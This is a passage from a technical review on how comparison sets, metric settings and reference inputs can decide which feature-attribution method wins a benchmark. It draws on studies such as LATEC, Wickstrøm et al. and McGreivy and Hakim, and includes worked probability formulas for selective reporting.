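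|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Gradient × Input | 5.8 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 7.2 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.6 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The first three methods again rank close together on every criterion, even with a new task and architecture, while the SHAP methods again spread out on robustness. KernelSHAP has the best average rank of the three SHAP methods for faithfulness, though it was far behind on LATEC's images. But each method's ranks have a standard deviation of four or five places over ten metrics, so a gap of two places between the averages is weak evidence.

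Expected Gradients did well mainly on robustness, which Ma and colleagues contrast with its results in LATEC. A researcher who had relied on LATEC to choose it as representative of the strongest competing methods would have missed the ones that did best on faithfulness here. Ma and colleagues used LATEC's code for three-dimensional inputs, so the two benchmarks may share implementation quirks. The network also predicted only modestly well, with a concordance index of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

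*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for scanned documents, divides the methods differently. It tests 13 methods with 17 metrics on eight datasets and four models that combine text, layout and images. It groups attribution methods into those based on backpropagation, such as Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, and those based on perturbation, such as occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP. DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP therefore fall into different groups, which is consistent with LATEC, where KernelSHAP resembled LIME.

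Saifullah and colleagues also chose the reference inputs more systematically. For each modality, they listed several candidates to represent missing information and tried every combination. They randomly replaced between 10% and 80% of the features, using three random seeds, and measured how well the model still performed. They wanted replacements that remove information without creating inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. The choice doesn't depend on how any attribution method scores, so it can't be tuned to favour one.

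Scores were added up within each word or image patch, and the totals were scaled down for larger groups, so that fine-grained and coarse methods could be compared. A three-token word with a total score of 3 therefore gets 1. This can change which methods look alike, because two pixel-level heatmaps that differ greatly within patches become identical if their sums for each patch match.

Occlusion was the most faithful and interpretable method overall in DocXEval, whereas it ranked only in the middle on LATEC's images. The grouping may have helped, because occlusion already removes whole groups of features. LATEC's results on region perturbation also suggest this, though neither benchmark isolates the effect.

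### Methods that answer different questions

Some methods in a comparison set disagree because they measure different things. Koenen and Wright argue that this causes much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues reported. They divide the methods into four groups. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input. Gradient × Input and LRP divide the output itself among the input features, with an implicit reference. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explain the difference from a reference input that the user chooses. Shapley-based methods explain the difference from the average prediction.

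Koenen and Wright use simulated data in which the outcome is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are normally distributed around 0 and 2, $X_3$ is uniform between −1 and 2, and $X_4$ is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Suppose a model has learned this function exactly, and the input to explain is (0.5, 2.2, 1, 1). The methods would then give these scores:

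| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $X_3$ |
| Gradient × Input | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 | $X_2$ |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1 | 1 | $X_2$ |
| Integrated Gradients, average reference | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.6 | $X_3$ |
| Expected Gradients | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | $X_4$ |

None of these scores contains an estimation error. $X_2$ contributes the most to the output, but its value is close to average, so it explains little of the difference between this output and a typical one. Expected Gradients gives $X_3$ a score of zero because $X_3^2$ is 1 here, which is also its average in the data.

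The example shows why a benchmark's question needs to be stated before a representative is picked. Removing $X_2$ lowers the output by 2.2 if the metric sets removed features to zero, but by only 0.2 if it replaces them with their averages. Each version favours the attribution that uses the same reference, and such metric settings can determine which method ranks first.

The two Integrated Gradients rows also show that two sets of scores can correlate perfectly across inputs but rank features differently within one input. The scores for $X_2$ are always exactly 2 higher with a zero reference than with an average reference, and this constant shift can move $X_2$ from first place to last. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, Koenen and Wright found high correlations across inputs between most methods other than plain gradients, but the methods still disagreed about which features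 mattered most for an individual.

### What kind of similarity justifies dropping a member

Training-data attribution methods are a useful parallel to methods that score input features. They score how much each training document influenced a model's output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned language models, one for each pairing of seven base models with five tasks. The methods rely on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

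Schoenegger and Roth measured similarity in three ways. They checked whether two methods represent the same documents as similar to each other, whether their scores rank all documents in a similar order, and whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents the other ranks higher.

The methods clustered largely by type, and the clusters were fairly stable across models and tasks. Within a type, though, agreement could depend on the task. Two gradient methods, one adjusted for the optimizer and the other for the curvature of the loss, barely predicted each other's order on general instruction data. The accuracy of the pairwise predictions was 0.56, where chance is 0.5. It was 11 to 20 percentage points higher on the other tasks.

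The three measures also gave different results for the same pair. Simple gradient methods and the curvature-adjusted one had very similar representations and predicted each other's pairwise choices well, but the correlation between their rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth think this suggests that one method may be able to substitute for another even when their rank correlation is low.

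Their prediction test is weaker support for this than it seems. It fits a logistic regression with one weight and no intercept, separately for each output being explained. Such a model can learn only whether the second method follows the first one's order or reverses it. Its accuracy is therefore roughly

$$\frac{1 + |\tau|}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would reach 100%. High accuracy together with a correlation near zero would mean that the order agrees for some outputs and reverses for others. A method like that is a poor substitute unless the user knows in advance which case applies.

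Methods that attribute a prediction to input features can likewise have similar attributions, similar scores on a metric, or similar ranks in a benchmark. Similar attributions are the best reason to drop a member. If two methods produce nearly the same heatmap for every input in a study, they will usually score about the same on any metric that needs only the heatmap. Gevaert and colleagues separate these metrics from ones that require rerunning the method, such as robustness tests on altered inputs. To expect similar scores on those, the heatmaps must also match on the altered inputs.

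Similar scores are a weaker reason to leave out a method. Two different heatmaps can get the same deletion score, and on vision transformers, relevance from positional encodings and AttnLRP got nearly the same one. A study can drop one of the two if it only claims to beat that score on that model and dataset, but then it can't draw conclusions about another metric or about what the explanations show.

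Similar ranks are the weakest reason to drop a method, because ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. Suppose two related methods rank first and second with scores of 0.90 and 0.60. If the stronger one were dropped, a new method scoring 0.75 would rank first instead of second. LATEC reports similar ranks for Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT. This makes them good candidates for removal, but only a comparison of their heatmaps, or the proof for bias-free ReLU networks with a zero reference, can show that one of them is redundant.

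## How selective choices can produce a winner

Authors who compare against only some members of a family can pick those members before or after seeing the scores. The timing affects how often the new method wins, even if every reported score is correct.

### Picking members after seeing the results

An idealized case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a new method and $k$ family members are equally good, and a benchmark ranks them by chance, with no ties and every ranking of the $k+1$ methods equally likely.

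If the authors name $s$ members in advance, the new method beats them all when it ranks first in a group of $s+1$. Each method in the group has the same chance of ranking first, so the probability is

$$\frac{1}{s+1}$$

Now suppose the authors run all $k$ members and then decide which $s$ to report. They can show a clean win whenever at least $s$ members scored below the new method. The number of members below it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $k$, and $k-s+1$ of those $k+1$ values are large enough. The probability is therefore

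$$\frac{k-s+1}{k+1}$$

With nine members in the family, the two procedures give these chances of a clean win:

| Members reported | Named in advance | Picked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% |

Authors who report all nine have nothing to select, so the last row is the same for both. A larger family gives authors more to choose from. With 99 configurations, a number LRP easily reaches, the chance of finding three that lose is 97%.

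By the same numbers, a win is stronger evidence for a method if the authors named the comparison methods in advance. A method that always wins is four times as likely to beat three members named in advance as a method that is only as good as those members. If the authors picked the three afterwards, it is only 1.4 times as likely. A reader who doesn't know how the authors picked the three can't tell which figure applies.

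Members of a family often succeed and fail together. In the extreme case, all nine get the same score, so the new method beats either all of them or none, and every entry in the table becomes 50%. If the scores are instead normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between members and none with the new method, the new method has about a 33% chance of beating three members that the authors name in advance and a 63% chance of beating three that they pick afterwards. Correlation reduces the advantage of picking afterwards, but it also makes three members named in advance easier to beat.

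Correlation between members can also help authors who choose their comparisons after seeing the results. Suppose the nine members form three groups of three near-duplicates. The new method beats at least one whole group 75% of the time, and the authors can then fill their table with that group. If they had named one member of each group in advance, the table would also have three competitors, but the new method would have a 25% chance of beating them all.

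Selecting test data has a similar effect. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared logistic regression with gradient boosting on 66 datasets. Gradient boosting did better on average, but reporting only selected datasets could support the opposite conclusion. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) made a deliberately worthless method look better than a standard one by reporting only 20 chosen datasets.

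Published results from a neighbouring field are in the direction the formula predicts. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, collected 28 papers on filter feature selection, which discards features before training a model. For 25 of them they give a win rate, the share of datasets on which the new methods beat every competitor. In their data, the win rate averages 87% for the 15 papers with up to four competitors and 65% for the ten with more. All ten papers with a perfect win rate used four competitors or fewer.

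This pattern has other possible causes. The papers with more competitors are mostly later ones, and Ebiele and colleagues point out that improvements are harder to find in a mature field. Those papers also tend to use more datasets. Even 65% is far above the 12.5% that the formula gives for a method exactly as good as each of seven competitors named in advance. Real improvement, selection or both could explain the difference.

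### Changing the settings of a metric

Authors can also influence a ranking without touching the comparison set, because faithfulness metrics have settings of their own. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, define two ways to exploit this. Let $F_m(a)$ be the score of method $m$ under setting $a$, with higher scores better, and let $A$ be the feasible set, meaning the settings that researchers in the field would accept. Intra-manipulation looks for the setting that gives one method its best score:

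$$\max_{a \in A} F_m(a)$$

Inter-manipulation looks for the setting that helps one method and hurts its competitors:

$$\max_{a \in A}\Bigl(F_m(a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F_{m'}(a)\Bigr)$$

The experiments use pixel-flipping, scored by the area under the curve of the model's output. A lower area is better, so the aim is to minimize the score rather than maximize it. The feasible set contains 18 settings, which combine three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three ways of replacing them (normal noise, uniform noise and blur), and the choice of whether to normalize the attributions.

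Wickstrøm and colleagues tested LRP, KernelSHAP and Saliency, their name for the plain gradient. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, replacing noise with blur was enough to change the winner:

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 (third) | 19.31 (first) |
| Saliency | 20.23 (first) | 22.96 (second) |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 (second) | 24.87 (third) |

Researchers commonly use both replacements, and with no true explanation to check against, nobody can say which ranking is right.

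Among the other datasets, inter-manipulation could put any of the three methods first on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency stayed first whichever method the researchers tried to favor. On ImageNet, however, they cut KernelSHAP's deficit against Saliency from 3% to 0.6%, which a reader might take for a tie.

The effects of intra-manipulation look larger, probably in part because of how the score is calculated. LRP's score on MNIST, for example, falls from 25.20 to 7.86. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 14, 28 or 56 at a time takes 56, 28 or 14 steps. Some of the published scores exceed 50, which suggests that the metric adds up the outputs without dividing by the number of steps. If so, removing more pixels at a time would lower every method's score. This wouldn't affect comparisons between methods under the same setting.

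### Averaging ranks over the settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every setting in the feasible set and averages the results. For $M$ methods it is

$$\text{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{r_m(a)}{M}$$

where $r_m(a)$ is 0 for the method with the lowest score and $M-1$ for the one with the highest. With the area metric, a low value is good. A method that always came second out of three would get 0.33.

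Averaged over the four datasets, LRP gets 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, so Saliency comes last, although it ranked first on three of the four under the researchers' starting settings. Its value on ImageNet is also 0.41, which is worse than always coming second, so it must have come last there under some settings, with another method first. The search for manipulations did not find those settings, presumably because inter-manipulation rewards large gaps between scores rather than first place.

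A few of the published averages are hard to reconcile with the definition. The three methods' values should add up to 1 on each dataset, but on PneumoniaMNIST they add up to 0.91. On FashionMNIST, LRP has a value of 0.33 with a standard deviation of zero, which would mean it came second under every setting, but it came last under the starting setting. So LRP's small lead over KernelSHAP is weak evidence about either method.

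Even with better arithmetic, the remedy would take far more computation, and someone would still have to choose the feasible set. That choice can change the winner in the MNIST results. Averaging the noise and blur rankings gives Saliency 0.17, LRP 0.33 and KernelSHAP 0.50, where lower is better. If a researcher adds a second blur of a different width and it produces the same ranking as the first, Saliency and LRP tie at 0.22. With a third such blur, LRP leads with 0.17 to Saliency's 0.25. Each blur would be a reasonable setting, so authors could still influence the result by choosing which settings to include. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen feasible set can make manipulation easier.

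Like LATEC's ranks, these averages depend on which competitors are included and hide the size of the gaps between methods. Some recent papers use scores instead. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its ImageNet metrics over black, average-coloured and blurred reference images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement and measures how much the choice affects the scores. Averaging scores preserves the size of the gaps, but the reference image that spreads the methods furthest apart has the most influence on their order.

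### Why the reference input can decide the winner

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) investigated why the replacement matters so much. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and 11 reference inputs, including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The Deletion metric is a form of pixel-flipping that adds up the output after each step, so a lower score is better. The methods' ranking under Deletion changed greatly with the reference input.

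A linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ shows why. Replacing feature $i$ with a reference value $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

The best order for Deletion goes from the largest drop to the smallest. With a black reference, $r_i = 0$ and the drop is $w_i x_i$. Gradient × Input gives this score, as do occlusion and Integrated Gradients when they use the same reference. RISE, which averages the output over randomly masked images, produces the same order. Picard and colleagues therefore prove that all four are optimal in this case. For any other fixed reference, the drop equals the Integrated Gradients score with that reference, which explains why a matching reference helped in the example with Koenen and Wright's simulated data.

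A model that outputs $3x_1 + x_2$ gives 2.2 for a two-pixel image with $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 1$. The table shows the output after one pixel has changed. Changing both pixels gives the same output in either order, so the first change determines the Deletion score.

| Change to a removed pixel | Output after pixel 1 | Output after pixel 2 | Better first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to black (0) | 1.0 | 1.2 | Pixel 1 |
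| Set to grey (0.5) | 2.5 | 1.7 | Pixel 2 |
| Add noise that averages 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 | Pixel 2 |

The plain gradient gives scores of 3 and 1, and Gradient × Input gives 1.2 and 1. Both methods rank pixel 1 first, which is the best order with black and the worst with grey.

The last row is a counterexample to another result in the paper. Picard and colleagues state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for Deletion when the metric adds uniform noise between 0 and 1. This noise is positive on average, so adding it to a pixel with a large positive weight raises the output, and the gradient's order gives the highest Deletion score instead of the lowest. The proof seems to have a sign reversed, since the result would hold if the metric subtracted the noise. The general conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the reference input.

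Unlike Deletion, Insertion starts with an image made entirely of the reference, restores the most important pixels first and rewards a rapid rise in the output. On the ResNet50, Insertion was much less sensitive than Deletion, although both have the same best pixel order in a linear model and so should be equally sensitive.

Picard and colleagues trace the steadier ranking to out-of-distribution images, which differ from anything the model saw in training. They measured how far each image was from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the Insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the Deletion score came from more familiar ones. Insertion favours methods that make the image recognizable to the model in as few steps as possible, whichever reference the metric starts from. The steadier ranking may therefore reflect how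 the model handles unfamiliar images more than how faithful the attributions are.

Insertion was less steady on a vision transformer, where it depended more on the reference. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score as a remedy, but the ranking was still unstable when Picard and colleagues tried this with ten reference inputs.

A better reference is hard to find because references that remove more information also tend to produce stranger images. Filling the gap with a generative model can leave the evidence in place. If a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow behind it, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead optimize an image so that the inputs to the network's last layer are close to zero. Their reference offers a better trade-off than the standard ones, but that doesn't show that its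 ranking is correct.

### Thresholds in localization metrics

Localization metrics usually have fewer settings, but one can be enough. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, examined the threshold that turns a heatmap into a region. The study scaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above the threshold and compared them with the outline of a skin lesion. The score is the area that the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The test used 500 images and seven methods, four of them variants of Integrated Gradients (IG):

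| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | **0.278** | **0.233** | 0.148 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | **0.157** |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| Guided IG | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Blur IG | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Plain IG | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

As the threshold rises, LIME moves from fourth to second to first because the other methods' regions shrink, while its own score stays the same. XRAI, which sums attributions over image regions, falls from first to second.

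Aksoy writes that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but the figure compares each method's score at one threshold with its own area under the curve across thresholds. For plain IG, the area is 33% below the score at 0.3 and 203% above the score at 0.7, a swing of 236 points, but plain IG ranks last at all three thresholds.

Aksoy recommends using the area under the curve, which ranks XRAI first and LIME second. This avoids picking a single threshold, but it gives equal weight to thresholds that a user might never choose. The curve also covers only thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, a width of 0.9. LIME has the same score at every threshold, so its area is 10% below that score because of the width of the range, regardless of LIME's quality. The results come from one dataset and one classifier, so the ranking may not apply elsewhere.

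### How the choices multiply

In the skin-lesion results, the winner also depends on both which members are compared and which settings are used. Suppose an author wants to claim that LIME beats Integrated Gradients (IG). At a threshold of 0.3, LIME beats plain IG, Blur IG and Guided IG but loses to SmoothGrad IG. The author could make LIME beat every variant in the comparison by leaving out SmoothGrad IG, or by keeping all four variants and raising the threshold to 0.5. Fixing only one of these choices in advance would still let the author get the result through the other.

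The number of possible tables grows quickly. There are 84 ways to pick three members out of nine, and with 18 metric settings this makes 1,512 tables. The probability of a win grows too. If a single setting gives a win with probability $p$, and the rankings under $m$ settings are independent, the chance that at least one of them gives a win is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

With two metric settings, an equally good method's chance of beating three members named in advance rises from 25% to 44%, and its chance of beating three picked afterwards rises from 70% to 91%. With 18 settings, it would have an 85% chance of beating all nine members under at least one setting. Reporting the whole family is therefore no protection if the authors choose the settings after seeing the results. Real rankings are usually similar across settings, which makes the increase smaller, and if they were identical there would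 be no increase.

The description of a method can also leave out a choice. Wickstrøm and colleagues identify their version of LRP by the original LRP paper and the software library, but do not name a propagation rule. Their 18 settings are all ways to evaluate that one configuration, so trying other rules would add to the possible outcomes.

In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of growth in a different field by reanalysing a benchmark of 13 methods for predicting patient survival. They made 288 versions of the study from nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to combine scores. Eight methods came first in at least one version, and four others reached second place. Even the remaining method, which ignores everything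 known about the individual patient, reached third.

Nießl and colleagues also started from the original study and changed one choice at a time to improve each method's result. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, without a search through all 288 versions, and 11 needed no more than two changes. The performance measure and the datasets generally mattered most, so fixing those two in advance would have removed much of the variation.

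These experiments show that a ranking can change, but they aren't evidence that authors change rankings on purpose. Wickstrøm, Picard, Aksoy and their colleagues changed the settings themselves and did not investigate how other authors had chosen theirs. Nießl and colleagues believe that very few researchers intend to cheat, and *The UCR Time Series Archive* notes that an outsider usually can't tell whether authors chose a subset before or after seeing the results. Honest authors can also introduce the bias without noticing. For example, they might check a competitor's code for errors only when it scores surprisingly well, and then drop that competitor if they find one.

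## What surveys of published papers find

Finding out what authors usually do requires a survey of many papers, because experiments on selective evaluation only show what authors could do. Several such surveys exist for explanation methods, but they mostly counted kinds of evaluation and seldom looked at which competing methods authors chose. The closest counts of weak or selective comparisons come from other fields.

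### Counts in explanation research

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduce an explanation method, found by searching titles from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% supported the new method only with examples, such as a few convincing heatmaps. Another 58% used quantitative measures, and 22% tested the explanations on people; some did both.

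A paper can report a quantitative measure without comparing methods, because authors can score only their own. Nauta and colleagues classified each measure by the property it tests, so their classification doesn't show whether a competing method was also scored. But if, as they report, 33% of the papers offer only examples, at most 67% can include a systematic test against another method. This limit applies to the main text, since the reviewers did not read appendices.

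Even among the papers that included measurements, 73 measured only one property, most often how well the explanation agrees with what people already believe. A heatmap can score well on that without reflecting what the model uses.

In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "if you had earned $1,000 more, you would have got the loan." They found some form of comparative test for 40 of the methods. According to a footnote, the 40 include papers that tested only variants of their own algorithm, so fewer than 40 methods were compared with somebody else's, though the exact number is unknown. Only seven papers compared methods in a user study. Keane and colleagues also note that recent papers report comparisons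 more often and that many groups now publish their code.

A newer survey, *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (2024), covers tools that explain, for example, why a model flagged a piece of code as vulnerable. About 60% of the studies compare with no other method, and about 8.3% compare with more than four. Eight of the 14 studies on vulnerability detection used at least two competitors, but only two papers had any competitors in common. This makes it hard to combine their results. If one paper shows that A beats B and another shows that C beats D, readers still can't tell how A compares with C.

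*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found four studies that compared several explanation methods with each other. Another 23 combined several methods in one system, and most of the rest used a single method.

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large count, which used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers propose a new method, 56% claim to test faithfulness and 11% include a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The sample was so small that the true rate of agreement could be between about 70% and 96%. Low figures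 such as the 11% are the least certain, because a few wrong answers in every hundred would change them a lot.

Such percentages also depend heavily on which papers the reviewers include. The share of papers with user tests is 22% in the first of these surveys and 11% in the last, while *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a share below 1% for the wider literature. A count of comparison sets would presumably vary too.

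### Weak competitors in fluid simulation

The most detailed evidence about the quality of comparisons comes from physics. Scientists who simulate fluids solve partial differential equations with numerical methods, and many papers claim that a neural network does this faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) set out two rules for a fair comparison:

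- Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- Compare with an efficient numerical method for that equation.

The first rule matters because a standard solver can trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.1%, while a network takes one second and has an error of 5%. The network looks 100 times faster. But on a coarser grid, the same solver might reach an error of 5% in half a second, which would make the network half as fast as the solver at the same accuracy.

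McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper that compared a network's speed with a standard solver's on a fluid-related equation, excluding one type of network already known to be slower. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the network was faster. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 broke none. The 14 tended to report smaller improvements. In three of the 60 papers that broke a rule, the abstract reported the comparison with a weak solver, although the paper also included a stronger one.

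By their table, at least 41 papers broke the first rule and 25 broke the second, so the more common fault was running a suitable competitor at an unsuitable setting. The same distinction applies to attribution methods. Researchers who claim to beat LRP but run it with $\gamma = 0.01$ have chosen a reasonable method but an unfavourable setting. Readers who check only the method names in the results table won't notice.

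McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger competitors. The standard solver won seven of them, and in nine it was at least 100 times faster than the solver in the original paper. They chose mainly highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the field. The 79% depends on two specialists' judgement, but they passed a paper whenever they were unsure whether it met a rule.

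### Win rates in feature selection

In the 28 feature-selection papers that Ebiele and colleagues collected, new methods' win rates against all their competitors range from 33.3% to 100% and average 78%. Grouping the 25 papers that have a win rate by the number of competitors gives this pattern:

| Competitors | Papers | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 84% |
| 2 | 5 | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% |
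| 4 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 65% |
| 7 | 5 | 70% |
| 9 to 11 | 3 | 55% |

The win rate tends to fall as competitors are added, but not consistently. All five papers with four competitors report a 100% win rate, which is higher than the average for papers with one. The numbers of datasets, competitors and new methods together explain 33% of the variation in win rates. With three predictors and so few papers, some of that fit is due to chance, and the usual correction lowers the figure to about 23%.

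The averages by period suggest that the field's growing maturity and the larger number of datasets matter too. Papers from before 2010 had a win rate of 100%, with 2.6 competitors on average. In the 2010s the win rate fell to 75.7%. The average number of competitors rose only to 2.9, but the number of datasets doubled.

Ebiele and colleagues picked the papers by hand, starting from three studies they knew and tracing the competing methods back to their sources. They estimate that the sample covers about half of the new filter methods published over three decades. Their coding favours high win rates, because they counted all of a paper's new methods as one and, where a paper reported several sets of results, used the set with the most wins.

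One of their counts nearly addresses whether a few methods can represent a family. A popular method called mRMR selects features that carry information about the target (relevance) without repeating each other (redundancy). One version subtracts redundancy from relevance, and the other divides relevance by redundancy. Suppose feature A has a relevance of 0.6 and a redundancy of 0.3, and feature B has 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting ranks A higher (0.3 to 0.2), but dividing ranks B higher (3 to 2). Neither version is better on all data, yet only seven of the 28 papers tried both.

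Two of the 28 appeared before mRMR existed, so at most 26 should be counted. Even so, most authors in this sample did not try both of mRMR's two basic versions, which differ only in whether they subtract or divide. LRP has many more versions, and trying another one takes more thought than making that change.

### Disagreement about what counts as representative

A paper can include several competitors and still leave out a state-of-the-art one. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reports how many of 121 supervised learning papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference included a state-of-the-art competitor. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third settled disagreements. Sixty-six papers (55%) included such a competitor, and only three of the other 55 gave a reason for leaving it out.

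The reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper included a state-of-the-art competitor. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning that reviewers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 meaning that they always agree. On this item, the three pairs of reviewers reached 0.32, 0.39 and 0.67, and the study's threshold for poor agreement is anything below 0.40. On whether a paper reported confidence intervals, the same pairs reached 0.71, 0.61 and 0.72. The reviewers set aside two further papers because they could not settle the questions about the competitor, although they agreed on everything else.

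Király and colleagues conclude that the field has "only vague consensus" on what a representative competitor is. They say they can't tell how much of the 45% shortfall comes from authors leaving out the right competitor and how much from reviewers not recognizing it. The problem is probably at least as bad for attribution methods. In supervised learning, everyone accepts prediction error as the main criterion, so it is at least possible to identify a leading method. Attribution has several conflicting criteria, and even LRP users differ on which configuration is standard.

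Only 11 of the 121 papers (9%) compared their method with an uninformed guess. In attribution, the equivalent of such a guess is a null explanation, which is made without using the trained model. Examples are random scores and the output of an edge filter. Without this comparison, a method can beat all its competitors even if none of them does better than chance.

### Why authors' own comparisons favour the new method

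Most comparisons appear in papers that introduce a method. *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) argues that these comparisons usually favour the new method, though not because of deliberate manipulation. Authors know their own method much better than its competitors, so they notice when it behaves oddly and fix it. They have often also developed it on the same datasets they report results for. Journals and conferences prefer positive findings, so comparisons that the new method loses are less likely to be published.

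Unequal effort alone can have a large effect. Suppose two methods are equally good, in the sense that every configuration of either one gets its score from the same distribution. If the authors try $n$ configurations of their own method and one of the competitor's, each of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new method therefore wins with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

If one method is tested in ten configurations and its competitor in one, and each configuration is equally likely to score highest, the first method has a 91% chance of coming out ahead. This advantage can arise even when both reported scores are correct and there was no selection among competitors. It is smaller if a method's configurations all score about the same, but LRP's scores vary between configurations on many metrics.

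Results from other areas fit this account. Herrmann and colleagues cite a finding by Melis and colleagues that an older type of language model outperformed newer ones once properly regularized. Ebiele and colleagues describe a similar pattern in data valuation, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model. Each paper proposing a method showed that method clearly ahead, but a later benchmark found that no method was best overall.

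The proposed remedy is a neutral comparison study, in which none of the methods compared is the authors' own. Anne-Laure Boulesteix, who co-wrote the paper by Herrmann and colleagues, pointed out with other colleagues in 2013 that such studies were scarce. Neutral authors have no reason to want a particular method to do best, and they are more likely to know all the methods equally well.

Neutral authors may know all the methods equally badly. If they run every method at its default settings, the ranking partly reflects which defaults happen to suit the data. They still have to choose datasets and metrics, and Nießl and colleagues produced their many different rankings from a neutral study. Neutrality also doesn't guarantee that a family is well represented. LATEC compares only existing methods, yet it gives LRP one configuration per type of architecture.

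### Other reasons for a short comparison set

Authors have ordinary reasons to leave methods out, so a small or odd comparison set is not in itself a sign of bias. The best documented reason is missing code. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* partly attributes the lack of overlap between papers to this, since researchers who can't obtain a common competitor write their own version. Many of the papers then give no information about the version they used. Missing code has been a weak excuse for LRP on image classifiers since 2021, when Zennit made several composites available in one library. It is a stronger excuse for recent transformer rules. A toolbox that offers only LRP-epsilon can also narrow a comparison without anyone intending it.

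Page limits are another reason, since a results table with nine LRP rows leaves less room for other families. Authors may move the extra rows to an appendix, and a survey of only the main text would then count them as missing.

Computing time matters more for some families than for others. At the speeds quoted earlier for VGG-16, heatmaps for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images take about four minutes for each LRP configuration and about two and a half hours for Integrated Gradients. Evaluating the heatmaps often takes longer than producing them, because pixel-flipping with 100 steps runs the model 100 times for every heatmap. Researchers who don't have the computing time to do that for 20 configurations could still test them on a few hundred images.

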